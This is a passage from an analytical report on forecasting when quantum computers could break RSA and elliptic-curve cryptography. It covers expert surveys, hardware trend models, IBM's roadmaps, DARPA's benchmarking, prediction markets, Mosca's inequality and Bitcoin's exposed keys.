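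About seven of those remaining points could come from experts with low estimates leaving, rather than from anyone changing their mind. In that case, the people who stayed raised their estimate for 2035 by only two to five points. The low reading also rose, from 17% to 28%, and waiting explains five or six of those 11 points.

### Bernstein's odds and Valsorda's change of view

Other forecasters made statements that are easier to check than "a live possibility". In a June 2023 talk to the US Federal Reserve's TechLab, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who coined the term "post-quantum", estimated a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032 (restated in Bernstein 2026). He was much more pessimistic about RSA's safety than the average expert in that year's survey, in which only ten of the 37 experts chose "about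 50%" or higher for the following ten years.

In his slides, he warned against the common mistake of ignoring advances in algorithms. That warning has held up well, since two years later Gidney reduced the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of more than 20. The dates are still uncertain. Anyone will be able to check the public forecast in 2032, but the forecast about a secret machine may never be settled, because a government that had one would try to hide it.

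Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, changed his position within a few months. He had been drafting an article arguing that engineers still had time to redesign systems for the larger post-quantum signatures, he wrote in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026). He abandoned that view in April because he now thought the work had to be finished by 2029 instead of 2035. He gave no odds of his own, arguing only that a non-expert who listened to the experts could not put the chance of a CRQC by 2030 below 1%.

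### How many independent opinions are there?

Valsorda says he doesn't understand all the physics in the new papers. He relies on the two resource estimates of March 2026, on Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google, and on Aaronson's warning. Adkins and Schmieg had set 2029 as a deadline for replacing cryptography, which isn't a forecast that a CRQC will exist by then. Aaronson relies on unnamed specialists, company roadmaps and what he hears at conferences. The two March papers weren't entirely independent, since one includes the other's result in a graph, and Valsorda assumes its authors had seen the other paper in advance.

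A reader who treats Google, Aaronson and Valsorda as three independent sources may therefore be counting some of the same evidence several times. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% probability of a CRQC by 2030, and that each warning is three times as likely if one is coming by then than if one isn't. The three warnings would raise the probability to 75% if they were independent, but only to 25% if the second and third repeated the first.

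The experiments are more independent than the opinions. Google, Quantinuum and the neutral-atom groups use different hardware, and all of them have shown that a larger code can outperform a smaller one. Bernstein's estimate also predates the 2024 surface-code result and the large cuts in the estimates since then. But the experiments show only that error correction works, not how quickly anyone can build a machine with tens or hundreds of thousands of qubits. On that question, the public relies mainly on people who work for the companies building these machines.

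### Should researchers publish attack estimates?

Aaronson ended his December 2025 post by warning that researchers who calculate the resources needed to break real cryptosystems might stop publishing their results. He expected this to happen at some point, and said that for all anyone knew, it might have happened already. He compared this to early research on nuclear fission. In February 1939 the physicists Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained fission openly in Nature, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels.

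One reader objected that anyone capable of building such a machine could also work out how to use it. Aaronson answered that people other than the builders would use it too. Companies already rent out quantum computers over the internet, and they might not be able to tell if a program submitted as a physics simulation was really an attack. Publishing an efficient design for such an attack could therefore help an unsophisticated customer far more than a government.

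Three months later, Google's team withheld its circuits for ECC-256 but published their size and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that the circuits exist without seeing them.

To produce the proof, the team runs a public program on the secret circuit. The program tests the circuit on 9,024 inputs for adding two points on the curve, the step that the attack repeats 28 times. It chooses the inputs using a hash of the circuit, a short code computed from the whole design, so the team cannot easily build a circuit that passes only those tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a thousand would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing every test. The program also checks that the circuit stays within the stated limits, such as 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The team then publishes evidence that the program ran correctly and accepted the circuit.

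Forecasters lost little from this arrangement, because they need the qubit and gate counts rather than the circuit itself. The secrecy may not have protected anyone, though. Valsorda called the approach "a bit goofy" because he was certain that others would rediscover and improve the circuit before anyone built hardware to run it. Schrottenloher's circuits and the open contest showed that others could do so within a few months.

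Jeff, a commenter on Aaronson's April post, pointed out a weakness in the nuclear analogy: Frisch and Peierls were hiding that a bomb was practical, whereas everyone has known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could break RSA. He added that if someone had shown the German physicist Werner Heisenberg a zero-knowledge proof of even part of their conclusion, Heisenberg would quickly have redone the calculation. Rivals who see proof that a better attack exists learn that it is worth looking for. Another commenter recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on an ordinary cryptosystem without giving details, and someone else worked it out within a week.

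The cryptographers and security experts Aaronson most respects also rejected the analogy. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. If publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps that needed to happen. Their case is stronger for now because no existing machine could run the attack. It would weaken if someone could rent a large enough machine before most users had replaced their cryptography.

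### What hidden evidence does to a forecast

If the best attack is secret, forecasts based on published attacks will give dates that are too late. If a secret design needed a tenth as many qubits, those dates would be about three to eight years too late at the growth rates used above.

Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from a lack of published results. Suppose a forecaster thinks attacks are equally likely to be still improving or to have reached a limit. If they are still improving and researchers publish every improvement, there is a 20% chance that a year passes without a new record. After one such year, the forecaster should lower the probability of continued improvement from 50% to 17%. If researchers hide half of all improvements, the probability should fall only to 38%. If they hide all of them, it should stay at 50%.

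Researchers were still publishing estimates in late 2026. In October, Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, analysed that company's 22,593-qubit design for breaking RSA-2048, and a week later Farkas (2026) gave a popular account in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. The only clear case of withholding among the estimates since Aaronson's warning is Google's, where the team withheld its circuits but released the totals.

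The next dispute over secrecy concerned mathematics done by AI. In *Every call*, posted on 27 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not endanger any deployed system. He had also heard rumours of attacks that would endanger deployed systems, but could not confirm them. His post depicts a caller who cannot distinguish the breakthrough from the rumoured attacks.

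Three days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explained how part of the secret had leaked. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers briefed in advance, had posted a hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone else used AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash. The title describes a quantum attack on some lattice problems, including a type that underlies leading post-quantum systems. Aaronson had not seen the paper, but assumed the result was correct and the attack too slow to be practical.

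On 1 December the computer scientist Ben Recht dismissed the talk of broken encryption as irresponsible rumour-mongering. He added in *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) that quantum computers had never factored a number larger than 15 and that he was not afraid of them breaking encryption. Four days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. The rumours of a discovery were therefore right, but outsiders still could not tell whether the lattice attack was real.

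Hidden evidence can point to a later date as well as an earlier one. A secret attack can only bring a CRQC closer, but companies can also keep quiet about hardware that doesn't work, which would make public forecasts too early. Forecasters without inside information should therefore widen their range of dates in both directions, and give an insider's hint less weight than a result that others can check.

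## How have trend models, company roadmaps and markets fared?

Forecasters without inside information can extrapolate from past improvements in quantum hardware to estimate when a machine capable of an attack will exist. Companies with inside information publish roadmaps with dates. The best-known trend model correctly predicted slow hardware improvement, but it assumed that the size of the required machine would stay the same. IBM, whose roadmaps have the longest public record, delivered individual chips on time but was late in linking them together.

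### A trend line drawn in 2020

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 52 quantum computers described between 2003 and 2020. For 40 of them, they had both the number of qubits and the two-qubit error rate. To combine these into a single score, they divided a machine's physical qubits by the number a surface code would need for one logical qubit with an error rate of 10^-18. They called the result the number of "generalized logical qubits". For a physical error rate p below 1%, the number of physical qubits needed for each one is:

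(4 × log(√10 × p / 10^-18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)²

At an error rate of p = 0.1%, the two logarithms are 15.5 and 1, so the bracket equals 63 and each generalized logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. At 0.5% it takes about 47,000, and at 0.01% it takes 900. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits and an error rate of 0.1% therefore scores about a quarter.

A score of 1 meant proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and a score of 4,100 meant the ability to break RSA-2048. The 4,100 figure came from a circuit that uses about two logical qubits for each bit of the key. At an error rate of 0.1%, that score corresponds to 16 million physical qubits, close to Gidney and Ekerå's estimate of 20 million the year before.

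For the forecast itself, Sevilla and Riedel used only the 39 superconducting machines since 2007. They picked out those that had set a record for the number of qubits or for the error rate, and fitted a steady exponential trend to each set of records. They then extended both trends, combined them into the score and noted when it passed each milestone. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated this 1,000 times with random resamples of the 39 machines:

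| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance (score of 1) | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 (score of 4,100) | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

These dates are based on very little data. In a typical resample, 11 machines determined the trend in qubits and only six the trend in error rates. Using only machines from 2014 onwards gave much earlier dates.

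Sevilla and Riedel also tested the method by predicting recent years' results using only earlier data. Nine of the ten results fell inside the model's 90% ranges, but some of those ranges were very wide. From data up to 2015, the model predicted that the best score in 2019 would be between 0.0000004 and 0.16. The tests covered at most four years ahead, while the forecast for RSA-2048 extends two to four decades.

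The model's forecast for the first milestone was right by its own definition, because no machine scored 1 before 2026 and none is close now. Helios, with 98 qubits and a fidelity of 99.92%, scores about 0.03. Even a hypothetical machine that combined the 1,121 qubits of IBM's Condor chip with the 99.8% fidelity of IBM Boston would score only 0.13.

Google's 2024 logical qubit doesn't clearly count against the model, even if "proof-of-concept fault tolerance" is taken in its ordinary sense. Experimenters ask for far less than an error rate of 10^-18 in a first demonstration, and the logical qubit outlasted Google's best physical qubit two years before the date the model gave a 5% chance. A reader might therefore say the forecast failed, but it was about computation, and Google's qubit was only a memory.

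### How a smaller target changes the dates

The forecast for RSA-2048 stays open until 2039, but its target is already out of date. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 900,000 qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, which is a score of about 230 instead of 4,100. The Pinnacle design of February 2026 needs fewer than 100,000, a score of about 25. The table keeps the hardware trends of 2020 and changes only the target:

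| Machine needed for RSA-2048 | Score needed | 5% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original target, 2020 | 4,100 | mid-2039 | early 2050 |
| Gidney, 2025 | about 230 | about 2035 | about 2043 |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | about 25 | about 2031 | about 2038 |

The last two rows assume that the score grows at a constant exponential rate between the model's two milestones. In the model, the score grows faster at first because small improvements matter most just below the threshold. The full calculation would therefore give somewhat earlier dates. The last row also assumes that engineers can build the long connections Pinnacle needs.

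Smaller targets therefore bring the median forward by seven to 12 years without any change in the hardware trend. Sevilla and Riedel had listed three ways their model was optimistic: it used only the best machines, ignored connectivity and the trade-off between the number and quality of qubits, and assumed that exponential progress would continue. They did not list the fixed target, which made the model pessimistic. They also hoped their work would make commentators admit that earlier dates require hardware to improve faster than it had so far, but better algorithms and error-correcting codes have since made earlier dates plausible without faster hardware progress.

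MITRE's January 2025 forecast also extended a hardware trend, and it had the same problem when Gidney published his smaller design four months later.

### A simulation with two peaks

*Quantum Horizon*, the June 2026 study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, lets the target move. Its authors, Iosif Gershteyn and Jacob Alber, disclose that both have held cryptocurrencies. Their simulation draws random values from ranges, works out when a CRQC would arrive, and repeats this many times. It has four inputs:

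- The number of qubits in the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years.
- The number of qubits an attack needs halves every 4 to 20 years.
- A lag of 2 to 12 years separates having enough qubits from having a working fault-tolerant machine of that size.
- Mosca and Piani's expert surveys supply a second, separate estimate, which gets half the weight.

The first three inputs produce a hardware estimate centred near 2052, while the surveys centre on 2038 to 2040. The combined forecast therefore has two peaks, and its median of about 2046 falls in the dip between them, at a date that is not especially likely under either method. Gershteyn and Alber sensibly recommend reading the probabilities for particular years instead. The probability for 2035 is about one in six, but it ranges from one in twelve to one in four depending on the weight given to the surveys.

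The lag mainly moves the later peak, and removing it hardly changes the probability for 2035. Hardly any draws reach the required size by then even before the lag is added, so nearly all the probability for that year comes from the surveys. The best machines have about 1,150 qubits, and the lowest requirement the study considers is 500,000, a gap of about 8.8 doublings. If the number of qubits doubles every year and the requirement halves every four years, the fastest rates allowed, the gap shrinks by 1.25 doublings a year and closes in mid-2033. If each input is instead at the middle of its range, the gap closes in about 2040.

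This result depends on the size of the target. The study calls half a million qubits the most aggressive estimate of 2026, but Cain and colleagues had published their smaller atomic design that March. Their ten-day version needs about 26,000 atoms, and the study lists an array of 1,180. Closing that gap takes about 4.5 doublings, which the middle rates would reach in 2033. The forecast then depends heavily on the lag, since a lag of two years would put the CRQC in 2035 and a lag of 12 years would put it in 2045.

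There is little evidence for estimating the lag between having enough qubits and making them work with error correction. One small precedent is Google's 2019 chip. It had 53 qubits, enough for a distance-5 surface code, which needs 49. Google clearly showed a code of that size working below the error-correction threshold in 2024, five years later. The lag for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) might be longer because the machine is much more complex, or shorter because engineers will already have solved the same problems on smaller machines.

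The study's other weak point is how fast it assumes the qubit requirement falls. Between the early 2010s and 2025, the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 halved every 15 to 18 months, while the fastest rate in the simulation is one halving every four years. A slower rate is defensible if most of the easy savings have already been made, as Gidney believes they have for surface-code grids. But Gershteyn and Alber apply it to all hardware, and four months after their study appeared, Alice & Bob published a rough upper bound of 29,588 cat qubits for breaking ECC-256. At the simulation's fastest rate, the requirement would have taken 16 years to fall from 500,000 to that number.

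### IBM's promises and what it delivered

IBM began publishing detailed hardware targets in September 2020. The table compares its main promises, and one by Google, with the position in early December 2026:

| Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM: chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | delivered on time |
| IBM: linked system with 1,386 qubits | 2022 | 2024 | missed |
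| IBM: linked system with 4,158 qubits | 2022 | 2025 | missed |
| Google: machine with a million qubits | 2020 | 2030 | open; 105 qubits on its 2024 chip |
| IBM: linked system with 1,040 qubits | 2026 | 2027 | open |
| IBM: Starling, with about 200 logical qubits | 2025 | 2029 | open |

The first row is an impressive record, but IBM had promised more than qubit counts. IBM (2020) called the largest chip, Condor, "an inflection point" that would mark its ability to implement error correction. Fortune (2020) reported that Condor could be the company's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. Condor arrived three years ago, and IBM's first fault-tolerant machine is still about three years away. IBM's best-known calculation of 2026 ran on a different chip and used far fewer qubits than Condor has.

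The next roadmap did worse. In May 2022, IBM planned to join three multi-chip processors into a system of 4,158 qubits by 2025, and said that by then it would have "effectively removed the main boundaries" to scaling up (IBM, 2022). The system IBM now plans for 2027 would have a quarter as many qubits. Łysoń (2026) points out in *Jeden procesor kwantowy to za mało* that this is fewer than Condor had in 2023.

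IBM has also changed how it will build the 2027 system. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes an Ars Technica report that IBM will link two larger processors, each with over 500 qubits, instead of nine smaller ones, so the total stays the same. Such a change can let a company keep a headline target while postponing the harder part of the work.

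IBM has also changed the units of its targets, which in 2020 were numbers of qubits. Its November 2026 announcement still mentions passing 1,000 qubits, but it leads with the 10,000 operations that IBM's next processor should perform accurately (IBM, 2026). For Starling, the targets are about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Logical qubits and accurate operations are better measures, since Condor showed that a large number of qubits guarantees little. But the new targets alone don't show that IBM missed some of the old ones. IBM does attach a notice to its old roadmaps saying that it has updated them.

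IBM has changed its long-range date less than its intermediate milestones. In 2020 the company thought a fault-tolerant computer was achievable "within the coming decade", and in October 2026 IBM (2026) still expected to deliver one in 2029. IBM (2026) had backed that target in June with a plan to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years.

The main reason for caution is that Starling's design requires links between hundreds of chips, and IBM met its targets for single chips but was late with linked ones. In August, IBM (2026) reported that it had joined two cooling modules into a single cold environment. This is a necessary step towards linking that many chips, but still far from a working computer made of them.

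Even if Starling arrives on time, it won't be a CRQC. Google's compact circuit for ECC-256 needs 1,200 logical qubits, six times as many as Starling will have. The circuit also needs 90 million Toffoli gates, so Starling's 100 million operations might just be enough if every one of them could be a Toffoli gate. Citing IBM's 2029 date as evidence that codebreaking will be possible in 2029 confuses two meanings of "useful quantum computer".

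Google's 2020 hardware forecast has become more significant because breaking encryption now takes fewer qubits. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum group, said that year that it was poised to build a million-qubit machine by 2030, according to Fortune. To get there from 105 qubits, Google would have to double the number about every four months until the end of 2030. In 2020, a million qubits was only 5% of what an attack on RSA-2048 required. It is now slightly more than enough, and half a million would be enough for Google's own attack on ECC-256.

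### Inside knowledge and the need for money

Companies know about unpublished results, failed designs and delayed parts, so their forecasts should be better than an outsider's. But they also need investors and governments to fund the work, which gives them a reason to announce early dates.

In December 2025 Aaronson described one group of companies that was trying to solve the real technical problems, and another that had optimised for going public and selling a story to small investors and governments. He saw almost no overlap between them. He had begun to take some 2028 and 2029 roadmaps more seriously, including those of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum. He did not name IonQ among them, and he sharply criticised its claims about what quantum computers can do.

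His division is one expert's judgement, and it concerns how honestly companies describe their machines' uses more than how accurately they predict dates. A company can exaggerate what its machine will be good for and still build it on schedule, while IBM missed the 2022 targets even though its engineers are serious.

Companies also use outside experts to support their roadmaps. In January 2026, QuEra admitted in *What One of Quantum Computing's Most Respected Theorists Says* that the industry is "often accused of overpromising". It then presented Aaronson's view as valuable validation from someone with no financial stake, and quoted his remark that large fault-tolerant devices might exist by 2028 or 2029. But Aaronson had taken that possibility more seriously partly because of roadmaps, including QuEra's, so his opinion isn't an independent estimate of the date. It does add some evidence,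 because he had also seen the experimental results behind the roadmaps.

### DARPA's outside check

DARPA, the US military's research agency, can examine information that companies don't publish. In 2024 it launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build an "industrially useful" quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines this as a computer whose computational value exceeds its cost.

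The review has three stages. In Stage A, a company describes a complete machine and receives up to $1 million. In Stage B, it receives up to $15 million to produce a research plan that covers the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them. In Stage C, the company receives up to $300 million, and a government team tests the hardware and checks whether the machine could be built and would work as designed.

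DARPA (2025) selected nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April 2025. Eleven had reached Stage B by that November, according to Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). In October 2026 four more entered Stage C, bringing the total there to six. The companies most often mentioned in forecasts now stand as follows:

| Company | Type of qubit | Stage in October 2026 |
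|---|---|---|
| IBM | superconducting | C |
| IonQ | trapped ions | C |
| Microsoft | topological | C |
| PsiQuantum | photons | C |
| Quantinuum | trapped ions | B |
| QuEra | neutral atoms | B |
| Google | superconducting | A |

The list is not a ranking. Google and Quantinuum have produced two of the strongest error-correction results so far, yet both are in earlier stages than Microsoft and IonQ, partly because the companies joined at different times. DARPA notes that Google entered only in September 2025, while Microsoft and PsiQuantum came through an earlier pilot programme. Companies are also left off the list between finishing one stage and signing a contract for the next. A company in Stage C has a plan that passed close examination, but the tests that could show whether the plan works are only beginning.

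DARPA also estimates that at least one company is "more likely than not" to be able to create an industrially useful machine by 2033. This is one of the few official statements that give a date, a defined event and a probability, though the probability is specified only as above 50%. DARPA reasons that different kinds of hardware face different obstacles, so a problem that stops one company need not stop the others.

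The six companies in Stage C share one obstacle: they need a calculation worth more than the machine costs. If their chances of success were independent, each would need only an 11% chance for the chance of at least one success to exceed 50%. If there were only a 60% chance that such a calculation exists by 2033, each would need a 26% chance of building a suitable machine to reach the same overall odds. DARPA's forecast therefore requires more confidence in each company than it would if their chances were independent.

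DARPA's reviewers may be strict, but the agency's parent department now has an interest in one company's success. The department announced the four promotions together with a conditional commitment to lend PsiQuantum $150 million, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). DARPA also keeps admitting new candidates, and in March 2026 it invited companies with approaches it had not yet evaluated (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026).

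A second official test will be harder to score. The US Department of Energy has named eight scientific problems for judging the first fault-tolerant machines, but Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, points out that the department has published no benchmarks for them. Without a stated level of performance, a company and its critics could disagree about whether a machine has passed.

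### What a market price would mean

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens by a certain date. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities or dates from their users and publish the median. In both cases, the forecast is for the event as defined in the resolution rules, which may differ from the event described in the question's title.

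A contract on a "useful quantum computer by 2030" could have any of the following rules. The right-hand column shows what would happen if IBM delivered Starling in 2029 exactly as planned:

| The contract pays if a quantum computer... | Result |
|---|---|
| is fault-tolerant, according to its maker | pays |
| beats every classical method at some task | depends on how long the judges wait |
| produces more value than it costs | depends on the applications and the accounting |
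| breaks RSA-2048 or ECC-256 | doesn't pay |

The second rule is especially unreliable. A contract that accepted companies' announcements would have paid out immediately on the IBM and University of Chicago calculation, which ordinary computers matched within months.

A contract with looser rules can therefore trade far above the probability of a CRQC. If a contract on a useful machine trades at 40 cents, and a quarter of the machines that would satisfy it could also break ECC-256, the price implies only a 10% chance of a machine that can break ECC-256. The possibility of a secret CRQC raises the real probability but not the price, because no judge would know about the machine.

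Even a contract on codebreaking can have a misleading price. Buyers have to tie up their money until the contract pays out. If savings earn 4% a year and the market pays no interest, a contract with a true 50% chance of paying $1 in seven years is worth only 38 cents today. Some markets also settle in cryptocurrency, and *Quantum Horizon* found that none of the 20 largest cryptocurrencies, including those tied to the dollar, is fully protected against quantum attack. A winning bet that a quantum computer would break elliptic curves might be paid in tokens that could be stolen using the same machine, so the price would understate the risk of a break.

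Contracts tied to a qubit count can have the same flaw as the trend models. In 2020, a contract on a million-qubit machine would have seemed a cautious early warning of codebreaking. By the end of 2026, several published designs for breaking RSA-2048 or ECC-256 needed fewer than 100,000 qubits. If one of them works, the first CRQC could be running before the contract resolves.

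## When should an organisation replace its cryptography if the date is unknown?

An organisation can decide when to replace its cryptography without knowing the year a CRQC will arrive, but it needs to know how long its data must stay secret, how long the replacement will take, and how much risk of finishing too late it will accept.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until a CRQC exists. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed.

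The organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption until the migration ends in year y. Data sent on the last day must stay secret for x more years, until year x + y. An attacker can record it and wait, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a CRQC arrives before year x + y, the attacker can read the data while it must still be secret.

Suppose a migration takes five years and a CRQC arrives in ten:

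| | Years it must stay secure (x) | x + y | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web login | 0 | 5 | no |
| Satellite or car | 15 | 20 | yes |
| Medical record | 30 | 35 | yes |

A login only has to prove someone's identity at one moment, so an attacker gains nothing by forging it years later. But passwords and messages sent over the same connection may need to stay secret for much longer. Valsorda thinks it is very hard to make sure everything sent over a connection will be worthless within three years. So he thinks software should warn users about any connection without post-quantum protection, as the remote-login program OpenSSH does.

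For the satellite and the car, x is their working life. Manufacturers often build in a public key for checking commands and software updates. If nobody can change that key, its signatures must resist forgery for as long as the device is in use. In a comment on Aaronson's late April post, Gidney listed satellite control systems and processor updates among the products whose designers kept choosing vulnerable cryptography long after 1994. He conceded that many of these choices were understandable, since post-quantum standards didn't exist until 2024 and the new methods take more resources to run.

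The medical record fails the test even if the migration is instant, but migrating sooner would still limit the exposure, because each year of delay lets an attacker collect another year of records. The test shows only whether any data will be exposed, not how much.

### From a date to a probability

Nobody knows z, but forecasters have estimated probabilities for it. The 2025 expert survey gave an average ten-year probability of 28% to 49%. To get probabilities for other periods, suppose that the risk starts near zero and grows steadily each year. If P is the ten-year probability, the chance of a CRQC within t years is then:

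1 − (1 − P)^((t/10)²)

With P = 28%, this gives 52% within 15 years, close to the survey's low reading of 51%. With P = 49%, it gives 78%, somewhat above the survey's high reading of 70%.

Consider an organisation that needs five years to migrate and starts in January 2027. For logins, the danger is that a CRQC arrives before the migration ends. With P = 28%, the chance of this is 1 − 0.72^0.25, or 8%. The table counts both ten-year probabilities from January 2027 and compares starting then with starting five years later:

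| What needs protection | Start 2027, P = 28% | Start 2032, P = 28% | Start 2027, P = 49% | Start 2032, P = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web login | 8% | 28% | 15% | 49% |
| Business plans, secret for 5 years | 28% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Satellite or car, in use for 15 years | 73% | 87% | 93% | 99% |

The last row is only a rough guide because it extends up to 25 years ahead and depends on the assumption that a CRQC will certainly exist one day. The first row is more reliable, but it still depends on the assumption that the risk grows over time. If the risk were the same every year, an organisation that started in 2027 would have a 15% or 29% chance of finishing too late to protect its logins. Waiting until 2032 would add 13 or 20 percentage points to that chance, instead of 20 or 34.

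Waiting may save money, because tools improve and other organisations make the early mistakes. But if waiting raises the chance of a successful attack by 20 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if it saves more than a fifth of what such an attack would cost.

### Why the early tail matters more than the median

The formula gives a median date for a CRQC of 2041 if P is 28%, and early 2037 if P is 49%. An organisation that plans to finish on the median date has an even chance of being too late. If it will accept only a 5% risk of that, it must finish by the end of 2030 if P is 28%, or by autumn 2029 if P is 49%. Experts who disagree by more than four years about the median may therefore disagree by little more than a year about the deadline.

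The median forecast in *Quantum Horizon* is later, about 2046, but its 80% range runs from roughly 2032 to 2060. This implies about a 10% chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) before 2032. An organisation willing to accept that risk would need to finish replacing its cryptography by about 2032, 14 years before the median. Its deadline would be the same even if there were a 90% chance that a CRQC would never be built.

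Valsorda similarly argued in April 2026 that the question is whether people can be certain that a CRQC will not exist in 2030, rather than whether they can be certain that one will. He would still want to migrate even if the most likely outcome were no CRQC in our lifetimes, because users expect much better than even odds of being secure. The formula gives a 5% or 10% chance of a CRQC by the end of 2030, well above the 1% that he treats as the minimum.

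Cryptographers usually accept at most about a one-in-4.3-billion chance that an attack will succeed. A 1% chance is 43 million times larger. When Valsorda once accepted a one-in-537-million chance that an enormous attack would succeed, a reviewer objected, and Valsorda agreed that it was too high.

That comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because a designer can often meet the usual limit by making a key or a check value slightly longer, whereas replacing an organisation's cryptography takes years. Nobody can be certain that the replacements will stay secure until 2030 either. Valsorda's argument shows that a small probability is worth acting on, but not how much cost and disruption that probability justifies.

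### Encryption and signatures

Public-key cryptography has two main uses, and a CRQC would threaten them at different times. One is key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key to encrypt their messages. An attacker can record the exchange now and break it later, so the danger starts before a CRQC exists. *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) calls this the main reason for adopting post-quantum cryptography.

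Digital signatures prove who sent a message or published a program, and a quantum computer can't be used to forge them until a capable one is built. Google therefore calls the threat to encryption "relevant today" but the threat to signatures a future one, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026).

Once a CRQC exists, forgery could do more damage than eavesdropping. The digital-rights group EFF warned in April 2026 that a CRQC's owner could more easily plant malware in the core of any computer still using the old cryptography, and could impersonate that computer's users.

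Signatures also take longer to replace than key exchanges. Two computers can use a new key exchange as soon as both have updated software. A new kind of signature is useful only if everyone who needs to check it can, including owners of old devices with keys fixed in hardware. Valsorda had not heard of any progress on replacing the keys built into secure processors, and he will probably treat such hardware as little more than an extra layer of defence.

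Even a simple replacement can take almost two decades. Google (2024) pointed out that NIST, the US standards agency, deprecated a widely used function called SHA-1 in 2011 and recommends phasing it out completely by 2030. If replacing signatures started in 2027 and also took 19 years, it would finish in 2046. The chance of a CRQC existing by then would be about 70%, even using the lower ten-year probability.

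Organisations can keep the ciphers that encrypt the messages themselves. The best quantum attack on these ciphers is Grover's algorithm. Valsorda estimates that breaking a 128-bit key this way would take 2^106 gates, even if the attacker could run 2^64 gates in sequence, whereas Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 takes about 2^33 Toffoli gates. Valsorda considers demands for 256-bit keys a harmful distraction from the urgent work.

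### Bitcoin's exposed keys

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to control who can spend coins. In principle, coin owners have until a CRQC exists to replace these signatures. But Bitcoin's transaction record is public and permanent, so attackers can already collect any public keys in it and work out the private keys later.

Most Bitcoin addresses show only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the public key until the owner first spends from them. The earliest address format and the newest, Taproot, show the key itself. Owners who reuse an address after spending from it also leave their key visible. *Quantum Horizon* estimates that about six million coins, 30% of the supply, are exposed in one of these ways.

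Unlike someone whose messages have been recorded, the owner of an exposed coin can still protect it by moving it to a safe address. Owners could move about 3.7 million of the coins. The other 2.3 million are dormant, many because their owners have lost their private keys or died. For these coins the migration time is infinite, so Mosca's inequality holds no matter when a CRQC arrives.

The estimate of dormant coins is uncertain, because inactivity doesn't prove that an owner has gone. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to safer formats in December 2026. But those 200 coins are less than 0.01% of the dormant total.

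Babbush and colleagues value the dormant coins at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Bitcoin's users could agree to make them unspendable, but that would override their owners' property rights. If the users do nothing, the coins will go to whoever builds or rents the first suitable machine. Babbush and colleagues advise the users to destroy the coins first, but also suggest that governments legalise and regulate their recovery, like salvage from a shipwreck.

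Protecting the remaining coins requires agreement among people with no central authority. Post-quantum signatures take up much more space, and past proposals to increase the data each Bitcoin computer must handle led to disputes and splits. Fraudulent payments on a blockchain are also usually irreversible, whereas banks can often reverse them.

*Quantum Horizon* estimates that a migration started promptly in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, and concludes that this would be before even an "optimistic" 2035 machine arrived. That conclusion relies on a single arrival date, although the study's forecast gives a range. By that forecast, a migration finishing at the end of 2031 would have about a one-in-ten chance of being too late.

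### The case against haste

The new methods need much more data. The main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. This table compares common versions with the elliptic-curve methods they replace:

| Method | Use | Public key | Reply or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | key exchange | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | key exchange | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
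| Ed25519 | signatures | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | signatures | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |

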